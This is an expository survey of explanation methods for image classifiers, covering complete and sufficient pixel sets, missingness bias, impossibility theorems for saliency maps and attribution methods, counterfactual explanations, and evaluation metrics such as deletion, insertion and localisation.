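The inverse classification is the label the network gives when we mask the complete set and leave everything else. For the washbasin it was "toilet seat", and for a photograph of a ladybug it was "leaf beetle". These labels are actual outputs of the network, and none of the three gradient maps provides them.

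### Finding a complete set

Kelly and Chockler build on ReX, a tool that uses only the network's outputs. ReX divides the image into four parts and runs the network with every combination of them masked. A part gets the most credit, called responsibility, if it is enough by itself to produce the label. It gets less if it needs several other parts to do so, and none if it never helps. ReX then divides the useful parts further and tests the smaller parts in the same way. It runs this procedure from several random starting divisions (20 in these experiments) and combines the results into a ranking of the pixels.

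The search for a complete set then uses two images, a blank one and the original. The algorithm goes through the pixels from the highest-ranked down, revealing each one on the blank image and masking it in the original. It stops when the network gives the partly revealed image the right label with enough confidence and no longer gives the masked original that label. The whole procedure took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 on a powerful graphics processor.

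The result passes both tests, because the algorithm has run the network on both images. But it may not be minimal, since the algorithm keeps every pixel down to some point in the ranking, including any unnecessary ones.

Finding out whether a set is minimal can be very hard. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a given set is complete is co-NP-complete. Someone can quickly show that a set isn't complete, for example by presenting a smaller set that passes both tests, but every known method of confirming that a set is complete involves a search that can grow extremely fast with the number of pixels. The whole image also passes both tests, as long as the blank image gets a different label, so a complete set is informative only if it is reasonably small. We can't learn from the algorithm how much smaller a particular set could have been.

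### From 4% of the image to more than half

Kelly and Chockler tested two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the smaller MobileNet, and a transformer, Swin_t. They used about 4,000 ImageNet photographs and the PascalVOC and ECSSD collections. Sufficient sets took up about 4% of the image when ReX ranked the pixels and 14% when LIME did. Part of this advantage is expected because ReX ranks pixels by testing which combinations are sufficient.

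Grad-CAM needed 2,561 pixels on ResNet50, or about 5% of the image, but 30,465 on Swin_t, or about 61%. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, so its ranking of pixels may be a poor guide to what a transformer such as Swin_t uses.

The 1-complete sets were much larger, typically 53% to 59% of the image. This may be because a network's confidence depends on most of the image, since any background that slightly supports a rival class lowers the probability of the chosen one. The washbasin example is consistent with this, because its adjustment pixels reduced the confidence.

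But the search method probably inflates these figures. The published algorithm starts its search for adjustment pixels with the lowest-ranked ones, so it may add many pixels that have almost no effect before it reaches useful ones. It also requires an exact match to the target confidence, so it has to keep searching if one pixel moves the confidence from just below the target to just above it. The 53% to 59% range is therefore better evidence about this algorithm than about the networks.

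There is also a trade-off between the two stages. When Kelly and Chockler lowered $\delta$ from 1 to 0.5, the complete sets shrank and the adjustment sets grew.

A set that covers half the picture is a poor answer to "Why washbasin?" because it hardly narrows down where to look, but it can still be useful to an engineer comparing networks. Kelly and Chockler say they are interested in dividing an image's pixels by function, and they don't claim that their explanations are easier to interpret than others.

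The idea of restoring the confidence comes from Srinivas and Fleuret's definition of completeness, but a 1-complete set doesn't meet that definition. We can only recover the output from the pixels by running the network on them, and a different network would give a different result.

### Which questions a complete set answers

A complete set answers "Why P?" in the sense that it identifies pixels that are enough for P against a blank background. It also answers one counterfactual question, "What if these pixels were masked?", and the answer is the inverse classification. It doesn't answer what-if questions about part of the set, as the AND and OR classifiers show, or about replacing the pixels with something other than the baseline.

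Complete explanations can't answer "Why P rather than Q?" for most choices of Q, because the user can't choose the inverse classification, which the network determines. For one photograph, masking the complete set changed ResNet50's label from "colobus" to "guenon", both kinds of monkey. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the network relies on the muzzle to identify the monkey as a colobus. This is useful evidence about colobus and guenon, but it doesn't explain why the label wasn't a third kind of monkey.

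The inverse label was usually close to the original in the category tree behind ImageNet. In the most extreme PascalVOC case for MobileNet, though, the network had wrongly labelled a picture "ox", and masking the complete set changed the label to "moped". It would be odd to say that the masked pixels explain why the network labelled the picture "ox" rather than "moped".

We could change the algorithm so that it stops only when the masked image gets the label Q. But masking can only remove evidence, and there may be no way to get "boxer" by blanking out parts of a bullmastiff image. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid this problem by adding evidence for the other class. For a brain scan that a network labels healthy, they find the most similar scan labelled as showing a tumour and use ReX to select the pixels responsible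 for that label. They then choose a small rectangle in the healthy scan and gradually move its pixel values towards the selected ones until the label changes, enlarging the rectangle if necessary.

Using complete sets as the source, they changed the network's label for 85% of 560 brain scans while keeping each edited scan within fixed limits on visual difference from the original. They did the same for 67% of 277 skin lesion images, with looser limits on one of the measures of difference. Under strict limits, complete sets also did better than sets that were only sufficient. For many scans, the edits therefore show what would make the network classify the scan as having a tumour. But both networks had only two classes, so the experiments don't show whether the method could steer an image towards one particular class out of 1,000.

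### Masked images and training images

An ImageNet network doesn't normally learn from photographs that are 96% blank, so its output on them may reflect the blank area as much as the pixels that remain. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example in which a network correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the scan as healthy when irrelevant parts are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, masking systematically shifted the predictions towards "healthy".

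A bias like this affects both of Kelly and Chockler's tests. When the original label is "tumour", masking irrelevant pixels can change the label, so those pixels may count as necessary. Restoring the label may also require far more of the scan than the tumour itself, which makes the sufficient set too large. When the original label is "healthy", almost any small set of pixels would be sufficient. ReX checks that the network doesn't already give the blank image the label being explained, but this catches only the most extreme cases.

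Some transformers process an image as a set of patches, so we can leave patches out instead of painting over them, which is a better way to remove part of an image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows several partly masked photographs that transformers still classified correctly when the masked patches were left out. ResNet-50 gave the same masked photographs plausible but wrong labels. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 needs a value for every pixel, so we can't leave patches out of its input.

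Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the network's outputs by fitting a linear adjustment to the logits, so that a masked image tends to get the same label as the unmasked original. This reduced the bias and improved the explanations they tested on brain scans. But the training also rewards keeping the label "tumour" when the mask covers the tumour, so the correction could hide the change that a test of necessity is supposed to detect. Any resulting explanation also describes the corrected network rather than the original.

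Kelly and Chockler's results are still true of masking, because the network did output "leaf beetle" when those pixels were set to 0. The objection is to treating that output as the answer to "What if the ladybug were absent?" A reasonable check would be to repeat the search with several baselines and see whether the set of pixels and the inverse classification stay the same.

### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

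Other researchers combine sufficiency with necessity using probabilities or averages. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the two for a condition $c$ and an outcome $y$ as

$$PS = \Pr(y \mid c), \qquad PN = \Pr(c \mid y)$$

They compare sufficiency to precision and necessity to recall. Sufficiency is the share of cases meeting the condition that have the outcome, and necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that meet the condition. If all four inputs to the OR classifier are equally likely, "cue A is present" has a sufficiency of 1 for "yes" and a necessity of 2/3, because one of the three inputs labelled "yes" lacks cue A.

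This is a different kind of necessity from Kelly and Chockler's, which concerns what happens when we remove something. Watson and colleagues would call that the sufficiency of the condition's absence for another outcome. When cue A is absent, the probability of "no" is 1/2 in the OR classifier and 1 in the AND classifier.

The LENS algorithm lists all the minimal conditions that reach a chosen level of sufficiency and calculates how much of the outcome they cover together. It would return "A and B" for the AND classifier, but "A" and "B" separately for the OR classifier, so its output distinguishes the two, which a complete set does not do. In one test, a network had wrongly classified the text "read book forget movie" as a positive film review. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were jointly enough for the positive label, and that replacing any one of them with "plate" made it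 negative, so the network was behaving like an AND classifier with three cues.

Watson and colleagues' measures can also be used with a named Q, since we can calculate how often a change to some features produces that particular outcome. They work with two outcomes and say that extending the measures to more is straightforward. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because LENS goes through every subset of the features. They acknowledge that it can't be applied directly to images, and to explain a spam filter they first reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

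Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, use a method that does work on images. They replace the hidden pixels with values drawn from a reference distribution and average the network's outputs. A set $S$ is sufficient to the extent that showing only $S$ keeps this average close to the original output. It is necessary to the extent that hiding $S$ brings the average close to what the network outputs when everything is hidden. If $\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ are the two distances, they look for a small set that minimizes

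$$\alpha \, \Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) + (1 - \alpha) \, \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S)$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only necessity counts, to 1, where only sufficiency does. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the total is 0.05, neither distance can be more than 0.1. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, some set of features has both properties. That set has at least as many features as the larger of the separate sufficient and necessary sets, but fewer than the two combined.

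They tried this on brain scans in which a network had detected bleeding. The sufficient sets marked one or two of the bleeds but never all, while the necessary sets included at least part of every bleed. One bleed was enough for the network's decision, much as one cue is enough for the OR classifier. A doctor who saw only a sufficient set could easily miss the other bleeds.

Whether a set counts as necessary can depend on the definition of necessity. In one scan, hiding the necessary set reduced the output to about 0.64, the same as for an average image. Bharti and colleagues count this as removing the evidence. But if the threshold for reporting bleeding is 0.5, the label hasn't changed, so the set would fail Kelly and Chockler's test.

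In a second experiment, on photographs of smiling faces, Bharti and colleagues filled the hidden areas with realistic generated content. The sufficient set was the mouth. When they hid it and generated a new one, the new mouth was consistently smiling too, because the dimples and eyes were still visible. When they also hid the dimples and eyes, the generated faces had no smile about half the time. Realistic filling avoids the problem of blank areas, but it changes the counterfactual question from what the network would predict if the smile were gone to what it would predict with a mouth that probably belongs to the rest of the face.

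## What a single saliency map cannot tell

Sufficient and necessary sets can describe what happens when several features change together. A saliency map gives each feature one score, so it cannot represent such combinations. Since 2019, researchers have proved several theorems about the resulting limits. These theorems differ in which maps they cover and which questions they affect.

### Two classifiers with the same map

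The example in this part is our own. We write the AND and OR classifiers as functions of two numbers, each of which is 1 if its cue is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$\text{AND} = x_1 x_2, \qquad \text{OR} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

An output of 1 means "yes". Both cues are present in the input, and both are absent in the baseline.

Integrated gradients follow the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both numbers equal some $t$. The slope for the first cue is $t$ in the AND classifier and $1 - t$ in the OR classifier, and both slopes average 0.5 along the line. Shapley values average what a cue adds over the two orders in which we can switch the cues on. In the AND classifier, a cue adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. In the OR classifier, these values are reversed, so both averages are again 0.5.

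| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Plain gradients | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Output after removing one cue | 0 | 1 |

Any other method with summation completeness produces this tie if it treats the two cues alike. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so the two scores must add up to 1, and if they are equal, each is 0.5.

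Plain gradients do distinguish the classifiers. Each function is linear in each cue taken by itself, so the gradient equals the effect of removing that cue alone. The gradient map therefore correctly answers "What if cue B were absent?" for both classifiers. But the OR classifier's map is blank, so it doesn't answer "Why yes?"

With more cues, even the two kinds of map together are not enough to determine how many cues we must remove to change the decision. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if at least $k$ of ten cues are present, and the input has all ten. Shapley values and integrated gradients give every cue 0.1, whatever $k$ is. The gradients are all zero for every $k$ from 1 to 9, because the nine cues left after removing one are still enough for a "yes". But the number we must remove is $11 - k$, which ranges from 2 to 10 for these values of $k$.

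### A theorem about scores that add up

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar problem affects a family of methods on almost any kind of network. The theorem covers attributions that are linear and have summation completeness. Summation completeness, as the paper defines it, means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline, which can be a collection of inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients meet both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

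The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its actual value and the others stay fixed. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and has to choose between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly accepts the first possibility, in the worst case over all models that behave that way. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second. The theorem is

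$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who always answers "rises" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and someone who tosses a coin has 0.5 for both. Each reaches the limit without looking at the attribution, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The first condition is that the feature can vary around its actual value and part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

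We can see how the proof works with one feature whose value is 1, a baseline of 0, and a question about the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Summation completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Here are four models, with numbers of our own:

| Behaviour between 0.8 and 1.2 | Output at 1 | Output at 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, $f(x) = x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rises, $f(x) = x$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falls, $f(x) = 2 - x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
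| Falls, $f(x) = 2 - x$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each function is a straight line between 0 and 0.8. The output at the baseline can take any value, so any score can accompany any behaviour near the input. For a model with many features, we can use a function that ignores all but one of them, and linearity then gives that feature the same score as before. Every complete and linear method gives such a model the same score, so comparing a SHAP map with an integrated-gradients map doesn't help the user.

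The result affects inferences researchers make in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical trials paper in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the scores without further assumptions about the model.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem arises, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the models $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compare the sign of the score at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. If $n = 2$ and the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.75, we calculate that the signs differ for about 31% of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that the signs differ for between 25% and 50% of the models whenever the baseline average of $x^n$ is between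 0.5 and 1. This claim needs another condition on the baseline, because the signs differ for only about 2% of the quadratic models when the baseline is the single point 0.8.

The theorem doesn't directly cover removing a cue, because removal moves the feature all the way to the baseline, outside the range the theorem applies to. The AND and OR example covers that case.

### Eight datasets

Training might still tend to produce networks whose attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, about wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and abalones, and on three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks on each dataset and drew 20 test inputs at random.

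For each input, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then used the attribution to predict whether raising the feature would give a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. They repeated each prediction with 40 different cut-offs for the attribution score.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better, but failed in many cases. On the images, all the methods performed close to chance, although the networks had average test accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80%.

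The tabular results are good evidence that the problem the theorem describes is real and not limited to contrived functions. The image results are harder to apply to heat maps. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels per test, whereas people use heat maps to find regions. A small change in one pixel may hardly affect the network's output, and the direction of that effect is weak evidence of what would happen if someone covered the dog's face. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments don't test groups.

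### Accounting for the output or for its slope

In the toy example, gradients gave the effect of a change and integrated gradients accounted for the output. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no saliency map can do both in general. They use the recovery version of completeness, which requires a fixed rule that can compute the output from the map and the input.

The other property, weak dependence, applies to piecewise linear functions, which include all ReLU networks. Such a function divides the possible inputs into regions and is a weighted sum plus a constant within each one. A map has weak dependence if it stays the same throughout a region. Gradients have this property because the weights don't change within a region.

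Integrated gradients lack this property. Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at the point (4, 4). The second feature therefore ranks higher at (1.5, 1.5) and the first ranks higher at (4, 4), even though the output is three times as sensitive to the first feature at both points. The rankings differ because the scores include the slopes along the path from the baseline.

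The proof is a counting argument. With $D$ inputs, a function has $D + 1$ numbers in each region ($D$ weights and one constant), but a saliency map has only $D$ scores. If the map depends only on those $D + 1$ numbers, two different functions must share a map, and no rule can recover both outputs from it. This argument requires the scores to change continuously with the weights. Otherwise, a single score could store two numbers by interleaving their digits, though no reasonable method would do that.

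The theorem has exceptions. In a ReLU network without constants, the gradients multiplied by the inputs add up to the output, so the gradient map has both properties. The version of the theorem that uses a baseline also doesn't apply to linear models, because the constant cancels when we subtract the baseline's output from the input's output.

Srinivas and Fleuret address this by giving the network's constants their own scores. The full list of scores has both properties. They also combine the list into one heat map, FullGrad, but acknowledge that the theorem applies to it too.

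### No best map for every change

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found that eight methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the network over some set of altered inputs. Plain gradients use very small changes, integrated gradients use faded copies of the input, and occlusion hides features one at a time. The methods also differ in how they measure the error of the fit. Grad-CAM and FullGrad don't belong to this family.

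Their "no free lunch" theorem starts from the distance between the network $f$ and the class $G$ of simple models, measured by an error $\ell$:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G} \max_x \ell(f, g, x)$$

The distance $d(f, G)$ between the network $f$ and the class $G$ of simple models is the largest error that the best model in the class makes on any input. By the theorem, however well a simple model fits the network on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its largest error is at least $d(f, G)$. The proof finds an input where the simple model has a large error and builds a set around it. If the network belongs to the simple class, the distance is zero and the theorem places no limit on the explanation's accuracy.

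The OR classifier is a small example of our own. With both cues present, its gradients are zero, so the linear model built from them always outputs 1. That is correct if we remove only one cue and wrong by 1 if we remove both. The best linear fit to all four inputs is $0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which is wrong by 0.25 on every input. The best fit to the AND classifier, $-0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, has the same weights.

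The two fits have the same weights and differ only in the constant, which a saliency map leaves out. With the constant, we could predict all four decisions of each classifier correctly by counting any value above 0.5 as "yes". Adding the constant would not be enough for a classifier that outputs "yes" when the two cues match, because no weighted sum with a cut-off can reproduce those decisions.

Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first specifying a set of changes.

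### Directions that have to jump

Some users want an explanation that tells them how to get a different decision, which researchers call recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) calls an attribution method recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a change that the user can make and that achieves the user's goal. It calls a method robust if a small change in the input never makes the scores jump. The paper proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method has both properties.

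The model $f(x) = x^2$ shows the conflict. Suppose users want to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move $x$ by at most 1. A user at $-0.5$ has to move left, and a user at 0.5 has to move right. Between $-0.25$ and 0.25, either direction works. If the scores are negative where users must move left, positive where they must move right, and change continuously with $x$, they must be zero somewhere in between. A user at that point could succeed by moving either way, but a score of zero doesn't indicate a direction.

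The theorem places few conditions on the user's goal. The goal must depend only on the outputs before and after the change, and some but not all outputs must satisfy it. The user must also be able to change the input by a large enough amount.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a website that accepts a profile picture only if there is enough contrast in brightness between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, a user could get it accepted by darkening the background, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps. Following any of those maps would leave the contrast unchanged.

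Counterfactual explanations always give recourse when it exists, so for some models they cannot be robust. If every point outside a circle has the desired label, an input at the centre can reach that label equally well by moving in any direction. Two nearby inputs on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice.

When the purpose is recourse, Fokkema and colleagues prefer to keep it and accept jumps in the explanation. Question-completeness doesn't require robustness, so their theorem doesn't rule it out in principle. But the theorem does mean that two nearly identical photographs may need very different counterfactual maps, and the difference doesn't by itself mean that one of the maps is wrong. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of directions instead of one, much as a logical account lists several reasons. A single direction can provide recourse and be robust if the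 inputs with the desired label form a convex set (one without dents or holes), but few networks are simple enough for this to hold.

### Conflicts between counterfactual explanations

Replacing scores with explicit counterfactuals might avoid these problems, but no method for producing counterfactuals can have all the properties we might want. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine such properties and identify seven sets of them that no method can satisfy together. They also prove that every other combination is possible, except those ruled out because one property implies another. Their results apply to classifiers whose features each have a finite number of values.

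One impossibility result is that no explanation method can always return an explanation, build each explanation from features of the input, and guarantee that changing exactly those features changes the decision, whatever their new values. Amgoud and Cooper's running example is a classifier that suggests an outing. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountain if the weather is mild and a friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

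Suppose the day is freezing, the friend likes reading, and the classifier picks the cinema. It still picks the cinema if "freezing" changes to "mild", if "reading" changes to "climbing", or if both change, to "mild" and "skiing". So no set of features always alters the decision when changed, and the method has nothing to return. As with necessary reasons, this problem arises only when features have more than two values, as pixels do.

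Another set of requirements that no method can meet concerns new values instead of old ones. The method must again always return an explanation. The explanation must contain only values that the input lacks, and those values must guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are. This is impossible for the classifier that outputs "yes" when two cues match. When both cues are present, removing cue A gives "no" if B stays, but "yes" if B is also removed. The same is true of removing B, so no choice of new values guarantees a "no".

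According to Amgoud and Cooper, almost all existing methods give up such guarantees and return a single altered input that the model labels differently. This answers one what-if question correctly but may not show what happens under any other edit. None of the nine properties involves a particular alternative class Q, so a method could satisfy a compatible set of them and still not answer a contrastive question.

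### Whether highly ranked features matter

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) measured how misleading ordinary LIME and SHAP rankings are, which theorems about rich classes of models don't show. They used three tabular datasets about income, loan repayment and credit, with 200 test inputs from each. To test whether a feature was necessary, they let a search program change only that feature and recorded how often it found an input with a different decision. To test whether the feature was sufficient, they let the program change everything except that feature and checked whether a different decision became harder to find.

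On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three could almost always change the decision. Sufficiency was close to zero on German-Credit and Adult-Income. LendingClub was different because the grade that the lender had already assigned to the loan dominated the other features. LIME ranked it first for 98% of the inputs, and changing it alone nearly always produced one counterfactual. Even on this dataset, sufficiency stayed below 20% with the search program that looks for varied counterfactuals.

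A linear rule from the same paper shows why low-ranked features can matter. The rule outputs "yes" if

$$0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5$$

and both features equal 1. The first weight is 4.5 times the second, so LIME and SHAP rank the first feature much higher. But the total is only 0.55, and setting either feature to zero takes it below 0.5. The scores describe contributions to the total, while necessity also depends on how close the total is to the cut-off.

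The measurements probably make the rankings look worse than they are. On German-Credit, Mothilal and Tan compared changing one feature with changing 17, which gives the search far more possibilities. They also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per input and measured necessity as the share that the search found. A feature with two values can supply only one counterfactual, so its necessity can't exceed one eighth when they ask for eight. Combining the top three features raised necessity, but it still fell short of 100% when they asked for more than one counterfactual.

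Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, except for the feature that LIME ranked second on Adult-Income. A high score is therefore a reasonable hint that a feature matters, but not evidence that changing the feature would change the decision.

### What maps can still guarantee

Using several saliency maps, as AlRegib and Prabhushankar propose, helps only if the maps contain different kinds of information. Most of these theorems concern one score per feature, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues already allows a separate score for every class, so SHAP maps for a thousand classes are no more reliable than a single map. Adding more baselines to integrated gradients doesn't solve the problem either, because a sufficiently flexible network can have any output at each baseline. A gradient map does add information, as the AND and OR example showed, but the classifiers with ten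 cues showed that this has limits too.

A map can also be exact if each cell records the effect of one specific change. Suppose we black out each of the 14 by 14 regions in turn and record how much P's lead over Q changes. The resulting map gives correct answers to 196 counterfactual questions about that contrast. Its scores generally don't add up to the output, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. But the map doesn't show the effect of removing two regions together, and for the OR classifier it would be blank.

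The theorems also allow exceptions for simple models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied which assumptions are enough for an explanation to be informative. They start with the models that a user considers possible and that give the known output for the input, then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise, and not merely if it rules out a single model.

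By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the network could be any differentiable function. Gradients become informative if the function has small slopes and bends only gently, and counterfactuals if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and so are anchors, which are simple rules meant to hold a prediction in place. Both become informative if the trees are shallow. An explanation can also be made informative if the developer guarantees that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

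If we know how fast a gradient can change, we can use it to predict the output and limit the error of that prediction. Suppose the slope is 2 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Moving the feature by 0.5 then changes the output by 1, give or take 0.125. Moving it by 10 changes the output by 20, give or take 50, so we can't tell whether the output will rise or fall.

Bilodeau and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for small enough changes, gradients perfectly separate models that are sensitive to a feature from those that are not. But how small the changes must be depends on the model. The function $Kx^2$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 0$ for every $K$, yet a large enough $K$ makes the output change as much as we like within any fixed distance of that point. The claim therefore holds only if we limit how sharply the model can curve, as Günther and colleagues do.

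Such limits are not enough for every method. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if the output can change only at a limited rate, so SHAP and integrated gradients need stronger assumptions. Günther and colleagues studied tabular data and leave the consequences for images to future work. They mention earlier findings that image networks trained to resist small perturbations often have gradients that are easier to interpret. These findings fit their theory but don't guarantee the same for any particular photograph.

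The most direct defence is to choose a specific question and run the network to answer it. A single run gives the exact output for one stated edit. Bilodeau and colleagues ask more broadly whether any change to certain features within a given range affects the output, and they test this by trying random changes and reporting an effect if they find one. They calculate that, for ten pixels where a watermark might be, roughly 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the output can't change faster than the input, and it counts a model as sensitive if a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method wouldn't work for a whole photograph.

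Finding the smallest change that alters a decision is harder than checking a given change, as we saw for necessary reasons. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) proves that in some settings it is hard even to find a change that is at most a fixed number of times larger than the smallest. So if an edit suggested by a saliency map changes the label from "bullmastiff" to "boxer", running the network on the edited photograph shows that this edit is enough, but a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the photograph.

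## How to test whether an explanation answers all three questions

If an explanation answers a question about a network, it should let a reader predict what the network does. Few of the usual tests check this. In 2022, AlRegib and Prabhushankar knew of no metrics for counterfactual or contrastive maps. They thought researchers would first have to define tasks for these maps, and that metrics would follow from the tasks.

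### Deletion and insertion

Deletion removes pixels from an image in the order the heat map ranks them, highest first, and records the class's score after each step. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order. Both tests summarize the curve of scores by the area under it (*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, 2022). With a good map, the score should fall quickly in deletion and rise quickly in insertion.

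Both tests address "Why P?" They edit the image only in ways based on the ranking, and they track only P's score. If the probability of "bullmastiff" falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the result is the same whether "boxer" or "tiger cat" becomes the top prediction.

The toy classifiers show a further limit of deletion scores, which are useful for comparing maps of the same decision but not for judging a single map. If we start with both cues and delete one at a time, the AND classifier's output goes 1, 0, 0 and the OR classifier's goes 1, 1, 0. The areas under these curves are 0.25 and 0.75. The order of deletion makes no difference, so every map of a given classifier gets the same score, even one that gives cue A all the credit. The OR classifier's map looks three times worse than the AND classifier's, although no map could do better.

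### The COVID scan

AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe a COVID patient's scan that a network classified correctly. They explained the decision with Grad-CAM and a related method, Causal-CAM, but neither map highlighted the region that shows the disease. They then masked the scan with each map and ran the network again. It gave the right label both times, but its confidence was higher with the Causal-CAM mask, so Causal-CAM scored better on deletion and insertion.

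The deletion and insertion metrics test whether a map marks what the network responds to, so a map that exposes a bad shortcut should score well. The paper presents this as a failure of the metrics, but it is one only if we use them to judge whether the network's reasons are medically sound.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar also conclude that the network had learned the wrong features. The masked scans are good evidence that the network could reach the right label without the diseased region. They don't show that it ignores that region, because either the diseased region or the rest of the scan might be enough on its own, as in the OR classifier. Running the network on the diseased region alone would help settle this.

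### Localisation and ratings

Localisation tests compare an attribution map with an outline of the object. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses two. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline, and attribution localisation measures what share of the total score lies inside it. Both tests assume that the network should rely mainly on the object.

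Neither test checks whether a map answers any of the three questions. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, a counterfactual map that correctly marked the cat would fail if it were scored against an outline of the dog. A contrastive map that marked the dog's jowls would pass, but so would one that marked the dog's back.

Good localisation may not even help identify wrong decisions. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined 303,768 decisions by each of two networks, at the hospital that supplied the training images and at two others. Grad-CAM located findings at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. They also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the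 detector's score by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one network, the relation between concentration and correctness reversed between hospitals.

Asking people which map they prefer doesn't test the three questions either. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of animal photographs without knowing which method had produced them. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned examples, won with 1,045 points, ahead of two other methods with 763 and 643. The choices correlated with the body parts people had named as important, such as a tiger's stripes. This suggests that people preferred maps that matched how a person recognizes a tiger, which may not be how the network does it.

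### Metrics proposed since 2022

Researchers have since proposed several contrastive metrics. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes three earlier ones. The first tracks only the target class, so it ignores the effect on Q. The other two depend on a threshold that works badly when a map has few zeros. They can also penalize a good map if Q's probability was already low.

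They propose four replacements, three of them contrastive. One compares two classes, and the others involve groups, as in "Why sports car and not other cars?" or "Why car and not truck?" The two-class metric is

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

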